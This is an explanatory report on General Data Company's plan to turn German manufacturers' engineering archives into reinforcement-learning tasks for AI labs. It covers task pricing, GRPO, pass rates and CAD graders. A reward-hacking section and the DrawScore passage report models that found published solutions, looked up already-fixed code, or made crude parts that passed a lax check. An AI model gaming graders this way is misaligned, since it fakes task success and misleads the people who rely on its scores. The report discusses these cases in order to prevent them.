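# General Data Company and the sale of German engineering archives to AI labs

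## How AI labs use and buy training tasks

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large general-purpose AI models. A growing share of the training material they buy consists of training tasks. A training task combines an instruction to a model with a grader, which is a program, a second model or a list of criteria used to score the result. The trade began with mathematics and software and has since spread to office work. The General Data Company, a start-up in San Francisco, is aiming at mechanical engineering. Its founders say they license old drawings and design files from German family manufacturers, turn them into training tasks and sell the tasks to AI labs.

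An engineering drawing specifies a part's shape, dimensions, tolerances, material and finish so that a workshop can make it. A typical sheet shows the part in several flat views, with numbers beside the important features and a block in one corner for the part number, the material and the names of the people who drew and approved it. For older parts, the sheet may be the only record. A scan of it is a picture, so a computer has no geometry to work with until a person or a program reconstructs the part from the lines.

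A computer-aided design (CAD) file holds a part, or an assembly of parts, as geometry that software can measure and change. Many CAD files also hold the steps that built the part, such as drawing an outline, extending it by 40 mm, drilling a hole and rounding an edge. An engineer can change the 40 to 50, and the software rebuilds the rest. Exporting the part to a neutral exchange format such as STEP usually preserves the shape but not the steps.

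A tolerance is the permitted deviation of a dimension from its stated value. Designers specify one because no machine cuts a hole of exactly 25 mm. On a drawing, "25 H7" allows a hole between 25.000 and 25.021 mm, and "25 g6" allows a shaft between 24.980 and 24.993 mm, so any such shaft fits any such hole with a gap of 0.007 to 0.041 mm. A tighter tolerance makes the part more expensive and a looser one may make it rattle, so firms often set tolerances based on what they have learned from parts that went wrong.

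### Training on text and training on tasks

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to write exercises or mark answers, because the text supplies both. However, the model can only learn from what people have written down, mostly in the form they published, such as a finished proof without the failed attempts that preceded it.

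In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, a customer who buys a dataset for supervised learning (training on worked examples) receives prompts with correct human answers. A reinforcement learning dataset instead contains questions without answers, which the model has to work out itself. This describes what the model sees, but the grader often has a correct answer to compare with.

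This second way of training has a supply problem that the first did not. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that pre-training had the whole internet to draw on, but no comparable stock of tasks exists. People have to build most of them from scratch. Mathematics and programming came first largely because a program can easily grade the work, by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code.

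Programming also had a public archive from which tasks could be extracted automatically. Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how a project called SWE-rebench did this. The project started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. It then ran the tests on the code before and after each repair. It accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the repair, every such test passed afterward, and the repair broke nothing that had worked before. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original pull requests.

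A record of finished work can become a task if it shows both a problem and a checkable solution, but most records don't show both. Private records are attractive for the same reason as public ones, and competitors have not already used them. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to get another private code repository, but they name no example, so this is an informed guess. Still, the same reasoning applies to a manufacturer's engineering drawings.

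In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue makes a broader version of the argument, calling for data collection on the scale of current spending on computing. The essay estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text and expects labs to run out soon. 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, a Taiwanese news report, cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Drawings contain very little text, so a text shortage alone is a weak reason to buy them. The essay's point about gaps in the web's coverage is more relevant. Where current models do badly, willdepue observes, the web usually has little on the subject because the knowledge sits inside organisations or in people's heads. People learn a trade from far less material than a model needs, so better methods might remove the shortage. The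 essay grants that such methods may come, but replies that no gain in efficiency can supply information that was never in the data. This seems true of the reasons behind a particular tolerance on a particular machine.

Real records may also make better training tasks than invented exercises. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, explain that experts who write tasks from scratch now spend most of their effort making them hard enough, and that the results are often contrived. Their example is a task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, that uses more than a thousand words of instructions to request a travel itinerary. Writing the itinerary would have taken less time than writing the prompt. Kan and colleagues therefore value screen recordings of people at their ordinary jobs, because the task is realistic by definition and the recording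 shows the end state that a grader should look for. An archived drawing has the same two advantages, but it doesn't show the sequence of steps, unless a CAD file has kept some of them.

### One step of training

Software gives the clearest example of a training task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for Epoch AI in January 2026, describe a task in which a model must fix a bug. The environment, meaning the software and files the model can act on during the attempt, is a copy of a program at a point when some of its tests fail, along with tools to read, edit and run it. The model receives a prompt to fix the bug, reads files, changes lines, perhaps runs the program a few times, and stops. The grader then runs the tests and returns a score, such as 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

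The training program has the model attempt the same task many times from the same starting point, because a single score of 0 or 1 means little without knowing how the model usually does. The model's output involves chance, so the attempts differ, and some may succeed while others fail.

Turning these scores into a change of weights requires an algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model in mathematics, introduced; *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. The large closed labs publish little about their own algorithms, so GRPO serves here as a documented example of the type. It gives each attempt a score relative to its group:

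relative score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and two succeed. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the mean is 2/64, or 0.03125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.03125 × 0.96875, or about 0.174. Each success gets a score of (1 − 0.03125) / 0.174, or about +5.6, and each failure gets (0 − 0.03125) / 0.174, or about −0.18. The two large positive scores and the 62 small negative ones add up to zero.

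The training program then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the 62 failures slightly less probable. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, so that two lucky attempts do not change the model too much. The original version also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, but many later implementations leave this penalty out. After the update, the program moves on to other tasks.

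The same sum for other results shows what a task's difficulty does to training.

| Successes in 64 attempts | Relative score of a success | Relative score of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +5.6 | −0.18 |
| 19 (about 30%) | +1.5 | −0.65 |
| 45 (about 70%) | +0.65 | −1.5 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the bottom of the fraction to get zero instead of an error, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). The relative scores then make no token more or less likely, and the model learns nothing from the 64 attempts the lab paid for. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of GRPO, most visible on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

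Buyers therefore care about the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That minimum is sensible because a model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail every attempt in about 27% of groups of 64, and in about 8% of groups of 128. With groups of only eight, the figure would be 85%, and most of the computing would be wasted. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, because of a missing file or a mistake in the grader. One founder would accept a task with a zero pass rate only after another expert had solved it without seeing the answer.

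A task's difficulty also changes as models improve. One interviewee described a good collection as a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves. At around 70%, a lab might drop a task and move on to harder ones, probably because the model has little left to gain from it. GRPO's formula does not explain this cutoff, since the scores at 70% are as large as those at 30%, with the signs reversed. For a seller, the same task can therefore be too hard for one model, useful for its successor and worthless for the one after that.

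In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same relative score, which matters more as tasks get longer. If a model makes forty good decisions and a bad one at the end, all forty-one count as a failure. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, which worked better than scoring only the final result, but somebody has to supply a grader that can judge the steps.

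Grading is harder outside mathematics and code. According to Kan and colleagues, most graders are now rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a person or a language model uses to mark the output. Deutscher reports that human reviewers apply the criteria at Snorkel AI, a supplier of training data, where those for a single task can run to several pages. When two reviewers mark the same answer differently, the company takes this as a sign that the rubric is inconsistent and revises it.

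### Reward hacking

The formula uses only the grader's score, so an attempt that gets that score by a trick receives the same +5.6 as a legitimate one. Getting a high score without doing what the task's author meant to require is called reward hacking. If one of the two successes in the example is a hack, half of the upward push teaches the model to cheat.

The interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a good task. One researcher described models that searched for a published solution, and others that looked up later versions of the program they were supposed to fix, which already contained the fix. Another person said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Mechanical design tasks could also be hacked. For example, a grader that compared only the volume of a finished part with the volume of the original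 would give full marks to a plain block of the same volume.

A task's author rarely closes all of these gaps on the first try. Authors usually run a strong model on the task, read how it got its high scores, fix the grader and repeat. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". The problem stayed at the top of the list even though, by their account, models had started exploiting such gaps less over the preceding year.

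### What the labs pay

Most suppliers sell under confidential terms, and little information about prices is public. Barber and Denain's interviews remain the most detailed account. They interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing, and four others only reviewed the findings. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at the largest labs and at "neolabs", younger model developers such as the coding company Cursor. All are anonymous, and some sell the products they quoted prices for, so the figures give only a range that insiders recognise.

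Several interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. Unusually complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder spoke of seven figures or more, while a researcher at a neolab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a contract of the size the researcher described would cover between 150 and 2,500 tasks.

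Environments are priced separately from tasks. SemiAnalysis put a working copy of a website at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Such a replica can serve hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often serves only one but costs much less to set up.

Two founders independently said that exclusive licences, under which the material or task goes to only one buyer, also cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller who expects to find fewer than four buyers would therefore earn more from exclusivity, and few labs have budgets of this size. Barber and Denain do not say whether the range of $200 to $2,000 is for exclusive or non-exclusive deals, so any estimate of what a collection of tasks might bring in is very uncertain.

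Labs use the tasks they buy mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for reinforcement learning tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks, which measure a model without training it, by ten or twenty to one. Some labs also collect a model's successful attempts and train on them as worked examples. The main difficulty for suppliers is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher wondered how anyone could be sure that contractors were not having a language model write the tasks.

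Barber and Denain expected the picture to look quite different within a year. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote that the leading labs would pay more than $5,000 for a single decent coding task. That is well above the usual range in the January interviews, but prices in general may not have more than doubled, because the exceptional prices reported then were already for software tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task, because training on a poor task wastes expensive computing. A price rise would fit that forecast, though Mechanize sells tasks and so has a commercial interest in making it.

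Total spending has also grown. According to a September 2025 news report cited by Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By September 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that each leading lab was spending about the same amount per year on human-made training data, according to 張. willdepue estimates that outside suppliers take in roughly $7 billion a year in total. Snorkel AI alone reached an annual rate of $375 million in September 2026, after growing more than eighteenfold in about a year. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

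Some of the money will stay inside the labs. One founder in the January interviews had noticed "substantially more in-housing", as labs set up teams to build tasks themselves. This saves the supplier's margin and keeps a lab's training priorities confidential, and in a field like AI research the lab's own staff are the experts. The largest publicly known effort is at Meta, where about 3,000 engineers were to make tasks and environments full-time, according to Kan and colleagues. Those are software engineers, however. Barber and Denain's interviewees described similar work, mostly code, mathematics and office software, and none of their examples involved mechanical design. A lab will have far fewer staff who can judge a gearbox than staff who can judge a repair to a program. This gives outside suppliers an opening, although none of the prices above shows what a lab would pay for mechanical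 design tasks.

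## What is known about the General Data Company

The General Data Company is trying to sell into that gap. Its founders are Nicholas Torabi, the chief executive; Levin Schwab, the 22-year-old chief technology officer; and Paul von Redecker, who is 23. They run it from a rented house in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighbourhood and spend their nights phoning German manufacturers of products such as nails and car parts. They call at night because German office hours of eight in the morning to five in the afternoon fall between eleven at night and eight in the morning in San Francisco.

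All of this comes from one article by the journalist Marcus Schuler, who interviewed the founders on 6 November 2026 and published the article on the news site Implicator.ai on 21 November. Tech Show Frankfurt's conference speaker list, *Speakers*, describes Schuler as a San Francisco correspondent for the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the broadcaster ARD who covers AI and the technology industry. Schuler therefore knows both the German and the Californian side of the story. However, there is no second account to check the article against, and the people interviewed have an interest in making the company look promising.

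The company is harder to look up because searches for its name bring up an older General Data, which has nothing to do with AI training. Craft's company directory entry, *General Data*, describes a Cincinnati business founded in 1981 that supplies labels, printers and barcode scanners. Information about that business's customers and finances does not apply to the start-up.

### From a phone call to a sale

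The founders describe a business that finds family firms with archives, licenses the archives, converts the drawings into training tasks, and sells the tasks to AI labs.

The search has to happen largely by phone because a manufacturer's old drawings don't appear in any public catalogue. Often only the firm knows whether it still has them and whether they are on paper, on film or in CAD files. Family firms are a sensible place to start because the owner can often decide alone, whereas a large corporation would send the request through several departments. A firm that has stayed in the same hands for generations has also had fewer occasions to throw its records away.

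Under a licence, the manufacturer keeps its archive and General Data can use it only as the licence allows. This is probably easier for the manufacturer to agree to than a sale, since it may still need the drawings to make spare parts.

The company would add most of the value in the third step. The manufacturer is unlikely to have people who can turn drawings into training tasks. A lab has such people, but it would first have to find and persuade many small German firms, each with a modest archive. General Data's place in the market depends on manufacturers and labs each finding the other's part of the work too troublesome to take on.

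The company has to pay for calls, scanning and task-building before a lab pays for anything. It also has to pay manufacturers early if they want a fee on signing, but if they accept a share of later sales instead, they carry part of the risk that no lab will buy.

### The nail maker's ninety years of records

The founders' best example is a nail maker that keeps ninety years of records. The oldest would date from about 1936, decades before small workshops had CAD software, so much of the archive is presumably on paper.

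A nail maker's drawings could teach engineering because nails are difficult to make, even though a few dimensions and a grade of wire describe them almost completely. A nail machine grips a length of wire, strikes one end to form the head and pinches the other to form the point, hundreds of times a minute. Its dies and cutters wear out, chip and jam. A firm that has run such machines for ninety years has had to solve these problems repeatedly, and its drawings probably record some of the solutions, such as a harder steel, a different cutting angle or a wider gap between two parts.

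The founders' argument is strongest for the changes a factory made after a part failed. These changes would have helped competitors, so the factory had no reason to publish them, and they are part of the knowledge that willdepue says is missing from the web. The designs in the archive also had to work, because the firm's production depended on them.

The archive's age also helps because a firm with ninety years of records should have many more pairs of drawings showing a design and its replacement than a young firm would. For example, one sheet might show a cutter as the firm first made it, and a later sheet might show the version that replaced it. Together they record a problem and a solution that survived use, much as a repair to a program does in the software archives from which SWE-rebench drew its tasks.

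The strength of the argument depends on what the nail maker kept. Many firms file the current version of a drawing and discard the earlier ones. Even where earlier versions survive, the drawing may show that a dimension changed from 4.0 to 4.2 mm but not why, and the engineer who knew may have died decades ago. The change might have fixed a fault, or it might have suited wire from a cheaper supplier. A training task based on the wrong guess would teach a model a false reason for the change.

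A lab also wants a model that can design many kinds of parts, and nobody has published evidence that practice on nail-making tools improves a model's work on gearboxes or pumps. The founders would presumably license archives from many different trades, and their calls to makers of car parts fit that plan. The value would then lie in the whole collection, and would depend more on how many firms sign than on the nail maker's ninety years.

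### What Schuler could observe and what the founders claim

Schuler could establish directly that the three founders exist, what roles they hold and how they present their business. A visitor can also see the house and the working hours. These show that the founders are putting effort into the company, but a start-up with no customers could have the same house and make the same calls.

The founders are the only source for the rest, including the two most important claims, that manufacturers have licensed their archives and that AI labs buy the resulting tasks. A reporter who hears a founder on the phone to a car-parts maker can confirm that the call took place, but only the manufacturer or a signed contract could confirm the result. An outsider would also have to open the nail maker's archive to learn how much of it is legible and how much is invoices.

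None of this is a reason to think that the founders are exaggerating. Their account fits what is known of the market, in which labs pay outside suppliers for tasks and other companies are buying up business records. One of these companies, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within twelve months, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). This makes the business plausible in general, but it is little evidence of whether this company has made it work.

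### What the company has not disclosed

The founders have not publicly named the manufacturers that have licensed archives to them. Outsiders therefore cannot ask a manufacturer whether it signed, what it handed over, or whether it understood that the drawings would help train AI models. They also cannot judge whether a manufacturer was entitled to license everything in its archive. This matters particularly for car parts, because a supplier may hold drawings that belong to the carmaker.

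The terms of the licences are also unknown. Unless a manufacturer has granted General Data an exclusive licence, a richer rival could license the same drawings. It is also unclear whether manufacturers get a fixed fee or a share of sales, and whether they can withdraw their drawings later. Until the terms are public, outsiders can only guess whether the trade is a good deal for German manufacturers.

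The size of the business depends on the number of tasks and their price, and without those figures it can be estimated only very roughly. If 1% to 5% of the drawings in a hypothetical archive of 10,000 each yielded a usable task, there would be 100 to 500 tasks. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, selling each task once would bring in $20,000 to $1 million. The low figure might not cover the scanning and the engineers' time, while the high one could pay for a small team for a year. These prices come from a market made up mostly of software tasks, and the true share of usable drawings could lie outside the assumed range. The number of tasks would also be of little use without their pass rates.

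The missing customer names are easier to explain, because confidential contracts are normal in this trade. But "sells to AI labs" could describe a single small trial or a series of repeat orders. A lab may buy a first batch only to test its quality, so a second order from the same lab would be much better evidence that the tasks were useful. Without such information, the company's existence doesn't prove that labs want German engineering drawings, let alone that the drawings have improved a model.

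The company's funding is also undisclosed, so there is no way to tell how long it could keep paying for calls, licences and task-building if sales came slowly. Knowing who the investors are would help a little with the other gaps, since professional investors normally ask to see contracts before investing. It would be weak evidence, though, because they also back very young companies that have no contracts yet.

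## How an old drawing can become a training task

General Data has not published its method for turning drawings into training tasks. Research on AI and CAD shows the steps any such method needs, although the company may do parts of it differently. Someone has to scan or convert the file, recover the part's geometry and annotations, choose a question, hide the answer and build a grader. They then have to test the task for shortcuts that the grader wrongly accepts, and measure how often current models succeed.

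### From a sheet of paper to a graded question

An archive may consist largely of pictures even if the firm adopted computers early. Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada explain in *Ortho2CAD* (2026) that manufacturers often exchange drawings as images, which are easy to share and hard to edit and so give the design some protection. Software can extract dimensions and text from some of these images. Werk24, which sells such a service, supports only drawings made with CAD software, not handwritten ones. That would probably rule out most of the nail maker's drawings from its first decades.

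TU Dresden's *CADEXA* project, which began in April 2026, aims to automate this kind of reading because companies often still check and copy the information by hand. Drawings vary with the company, design method, software and local conventions, so standardised tools soon reach their limits. Each newly licensed archive probably brings General Data new work, so the cost per drawing may fall only slowly as more firms sign.

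CAD files need no scanning, but they are often incomplete. Scheibel notes in *Automatic Extraction of Dimensioning Requirements from Engineering Drawings* that tolerances and regulatory standards are typically on the drawing and not in the CAD model. A task author may therefore need both, and has to know which drawing belongs to which file. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tests this matching and treats it as the first step in reusing old designs.

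If only the drawing survives, someone has to rebuild the part in three dimensions, and the result has to be right because it becomes the answer key. *CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent AI models on rebuilding parts from 44 clean, computer-generated drawings. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 0.891 out of 1. A model can save an engineer time, but the engineer still has to check the part. A stained sheet from 1950 will also be harder than the drawings in that test.

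To hide the answer, the task author splits the material into what the model receives, what only the grader receives and what the model must hand in. In one of their tasks, Li and colleagues blank out the numbers on a drawing but leave the arrows and symbols, supply the 3D part, and ask the model to work out each missing number. In a real archive, the same number may also appear in a second view, in the parts list or on a later version of the sheet, so the task author has to look for it there too.

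The task then needs requirements that the grader can check by calculation. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a test of models that operate CAD software, ties every requirement in the instructions to at least one computable check, such as the number of cylindrical surfaces or the diameter of a ring of bolt holes. Each check allows a small deviation. An instruction like "Make the bracket sturdy" would not meet this standard unless someone specified a load and a permitted deflection.

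Task authors can test for shortcuts by submitting bad answers on purpose, such as an empty file, a plain block or the input returned unchanged. *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut in a small model trained with a reward that checked only whether its program ran and produced a valid solid. The model learned to make cruder parts that passed this check. The share of valid outputs rose from 75.2% to 86.9%, while a score for how well the surfaces matched fell from 0.307 to 0.191.

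Graders can also reject good answers. Joglekar and colleagues found a reconstruction that looked very accurate but scored zero because the geometry software had failed to compute where the two solids overlapped. In training, a fault like this pushes the model away from a correct answer. Li and colleagues guard against it by submitting the reference answer to their grader before they release a task.

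Finally, the author has to measure the pass rate. In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) discard any training group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and sample new attempts, but the discarded ones still use computing time. Li and colleagues adjust the difficulty instead. The hard version of their missing-number task gives the model only the drawing and the part, the medium version adds the positions of the blanks, and the easy version also gives the type of each number, such as a radius or an angle. The answers stay the same, so a seller could offer one drawing at three levels and remove the hints as models improve.

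### What to ask about a drawing

The choice of question determines which records the archive has to contain and how hard the answer is to grade.

| Task | What the model receives | What the answer key needs | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a part | Flat views with dimensions | The part in 3D | Compare the two shapes |
| Find an error | A drawing with a mistake in it | The correct drawing | Check that the model found the mistake |
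| Assign tolerances | Parts, their purpose and the available machines | Limits on fit and cost | Calculate both |
| Plan manufacture | A drawing and a list of machines | The workshop's sequence of operations | Simulation, or a rubric |
| Revise a part | An old version and a new requirement | The version that replaced it | Check the requirement and what should not have changed |

Rebuilding a part is the most common task in the research because shapes are easy to compare. Error-finding tasks are easy to make from a correct drawing, and one drawing can yield many of them. Kou and colleagues had experts add redundant annotations, remove necessary dimensions and insert wrong sizes or symbols, so the answers were already known. The planted mistakes may differ from those engineers make, so an archive with a firm's own corrected errors would be better.

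Revision tasks can also be made artificially. *IterCAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with programs that build correct parts and changes one or two features in each, such as the depth of a block, the number of holes or the size of a rounded edge. The model has to compare the altered part with the drawing and repair the part. A factory's revision differs because the old part matched its drawing and the drawing had to change.

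Manufacturing plans are probably the hardest to grade. Several sequences of operations can produce the same part, and the best one depends on which machines are free and what the workshop is used to. The archived plan is one workable answer, so a grader that required an exact match would reject good alternatives.

Most of these tasks require engineers. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test on large drawing sheets, annotators with engineering backgrounds set the requirements for each question, corrected drafts that a model had helped to write, and verified the answers. They produced 377 questions from 107 sheets. Kou and colleagues let models do more of the work and got 20,778 questions from 3,281 drawings, or about six each. Many of these questions are short and cover a single sheet, so each drawing would yield far fewer of the longer design tasks.

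### How a grader compares two shapes

The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. The grader lays the model's part over the correct one and divides the volume they share by the volume they cover together:

IoU = volume in both parts / volume in at least one part

Identical parts score 1 and parts that don't overlap score 0. *From Intent to Execution* (2025) recommends the measure for industrial parts because it requires strict alignment, but the measure is much less sensitive to small features. For example, in a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with four 5 mm bolt holes, each hole removes about 196 mm³ from a block of 60,000 mm³. A plate missing one hole scores 0.997 and a plate with one of the four holes in the wrong place scores 0.993, although neither can be bolted down.

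Chamfer distance compares the surfaces of two parts. The grader scatters thousands of points over each surface, measures the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other part, averages these distances in each direction and adds the two averages. Zero means a perfect match. Some researchers square the distances or rescale the parts first, so Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable.

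Chen and colleagues worked out how quickly an error's effect on each measure falls as the error gets smaller. If an error shrinks to half its size in every direction, its effect on IoU falls to an eighth, because volume depends on the cube of length. Its effect on Chamfer distance also falls to an eighth, because the affected surface shrinks to a quarter and the distances across it shrink by half. They checked this by removing blind holes with radii from 1 to 16 mm from a part, and the results closely followed the prediction.

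Their alternative, DrawScore, projects both parts into three flat views, as on an engineering drawing, and compares the lines. A small hole has little volume but leaves complete outlines, so halving its size only halves its effect on the score. The final score is the lowest of the three views' scores. Of the 1,007 outputs from existing CAD agents with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 (18.9%) had a DrawScore below 0.95. Of the 827 with a DrawScore of at least 0.95, only 10 had an IoU below 0.95. Current agents mostly get the bulk of a part right and make their remaining mistakes in the details.

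Li and colleagues deal with the same weakness by combining several checks. Overall shape counts for 40% of the score and topology, such as the number of through-holes, for 20%. The other 40% depends on marked regions that must contain material or stay clear, and each group of regions scores only as well as its worst region. A missing bolt hole therefore lowers the score by far more than its share of the volume. Their grader also compares parts at their actual size, whereas Joglekar and colleagues rescale both parts first, so a part at twice the correct size could still score 1. Rescaling is reasonable when a drawing gives few dimensions, but a machinist could not accept a part of the wrong size.

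### Training on public CAD models

Researchers have had large public collections of CAD models for years. ABC, from 2019, contains about a million. DeepCAD, from 2021, contains more than 150,000 of those models, with the steps that built them. Fusion 360 Gallery, from the same year, includes 8,625 human-made designs with their steps. These designs and DeepCAD's models are simple because they use only two operations, drawing an outline and extending it into a solid. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) notes that such resources are mainly for modelling single parts and don't test how parts work together.

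These collections also lack the drawings a factory would use. Joglekar and colleagues wrote a program that generated more than a million drawings, but the only dimensions on each were the overall length, width and height. A model had to estimate everything else from proportions.

With such data, researchers began to train CAD models by reinforcement learning. In *CAD-Coder* (2025), a model trained with GRPO reads a description and writes a program that builds the part. An attempt earns the full geometric reward of 1 if its Chamfer distance is below 0.00001. The reward then falls linearly to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, and is zero beyond that or if the program fails. Partial credit matters because exact matches are rare at first, so a grader that gave only 0 or 1 would fail nearly every attempt. *ConCAD* (2026) extends this by combining rewards for running, for design constraints and for IoU,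 so that even a program that doesn't run can earn some reward for the right structure.

Joglekar and colleagues used IoU itself as the reward. They started with an open model of 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 147,000 DeepCAD drawings paired with correct programs. They then used drawings from Fusion 360 Gallery for reinforcement learning, with the model making eight attempts at each and every result compared with the true part. This took 100 hours on four high-end processors. The average IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on 100 held-out parts, and from 0.35 to 0.52 on a more complex collection that the model had never been trained on.

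The researchers then dimensioned the same 100 Fusion parts by hand, as an engineer would. The trained model's score fell to 0.30, while GPT 5.5, a general model without this training, fell only from 0.74 to 0.68. This partly supports the founders' case, since a model that had practised only on tidy synthetic drawings did badly when the style changed. It also suggests that practice on one company's drawings may not carry over to another's. Because the trained model was small and specialised and scored below a general one, its results give little idea of how training on the same tasks would affect a leading lab's best model, which none of these papers trained.

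Wu and colleagues got a much larger gain by training a model to repair parts. The model first learned from 8,960 drawings with correct programs, then from 22,000 examples that taught it to repair a damaged part or leave a good one alone. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 4,480 new examples, with up to four rounds of revision per attempt. The reward depended mainly on the final shape, with smaller amounts for valid code, the right format and stopping at the right time. Average IoU rose from 57.4% after the first stage to 91.6% after the last. *From Intent to Execution*, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning, scored 71.8% on the same test.

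This result depended on the repair examples. The same reinforcement learning reached only 64.3% without them, and the model reached 60.4% when it was trained on them without reinforcement learning. The extra rounds of revision added little by comparison, because the fully trained model scored 89.9% on its first try. This is the best available evidence that pairs of worse and better designs make good training material, but Wu and colleagues made their pairs with a program, at little cost and without an archive.

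The wrong reward can also spoil the training. *CADENA* (2026) describes a model rewarded for GMS, another measure of similarity. On one set of parts its GMS rose from 0.686 to 0.729, but its IoU fell from 0.803 to 0.759 and its median Chamfer distance doubled. Rewarding IoU from the same starting point improved all three. Chen and colleagues found that DrawScore, though better at exposing errors in finished parts, was only slightly better than IoU as a reward. Training on DrawScore raised the model's DrawScore from 0.242 to 0.272, while training on IoU raised it to 0.263 and produced more valid parts with a better overall shape.

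Archives also face cheap competition from computer-generated tasks. Li and colleagues' program produces a part, its drawings and the answer key without needing an engineer for each case. Across the six models they tested, 13 of the 15 pairs ranked in the same order on 44 generated reconstruction tasks as on 63 designed by experts. Six models is a small sample, and similar rankings don't prove that the tasks would teach a model equally well. Still, a lab that wants practice in rebuilding shapes has little reason to license a nail maker's archive. The archive can compete better on questions whose answers a program can't simply invent, and tolerances are a good candidate.

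### Three plates in a slot

Suppose an old assembly drawing shows three plates, each 10 mm thick, side by side in a slot 30.2 mm wide. Every dimension has a tolerance of ±0.1 mm. The nominal thicknesses add up to 30 mm, which leaves a gap of 0.2 mm, so the plates seem to fit.

The gap is largest, at 0.6 mm, when three 9.9 mm plates go into a 30.3 mm slot. In the worst case, three 10.1 mm plates measure 30.3 mm together and the slot is only 30.1 mm wide, which leaves a gap of −0.2 mm. Some sets will therefore not fit together even though every part meets its drawing.

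If all four dimensions have the same tolerance *t*, the smallest gap is 0.2 mm − 4*t*, which is zero or more if *t* is at most 0.05 mm. A training task could give a model the drawing, explain that any three plates must fit any slot, and ask for new tolerances. The nominal sizes must not change, because widening the slot would also solve the problem.

A grader that compares shapes can't mark this task. The CAD model has plates of exactly 10 mm and a slot of exactly 30.2 mm whatever the tolerances are, so the IoU is 1 for the faulty drawing and for the corrected one. A grader that calculates the smallest gap does catch the fault, but it has a loophole of its own:

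| Tolerance on all four dimensions | Range of the gap | Shape only | Fit only | Fit and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 mm | −0.2 to 0.6 mm | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| ±0.05 mm | 0 to 0.4 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ±0.001 mm | 0.196 to 0.204 mm | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A model trained on fit alone would learn that tighter tolerances are always safer, and would specify a tolerance of a thousandth of a millimetre for a plate that slides into a slot. The workshop would have to grind and measure every part at great expense, if it could hold that tolerance at all. So the grader needs a limit on cost, or a minimum tolerance based on what the available machines can hold.

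The cost limit also makes the right answer depend on the factory's costs, which are not on the drawing. If the cost of holding a dimension is inversely proportional to its tolerance, and all four dimensions are equally expensive to hold, the cheapest solution that always fits is ±0.05 mm on each. If the slot is instead four times as expensive to hold as a plate, the cheapest is ±0.08 mm on the slot and ±0.04 mm on the plates, which costs about 11% less than ±0.05 mm throughout.

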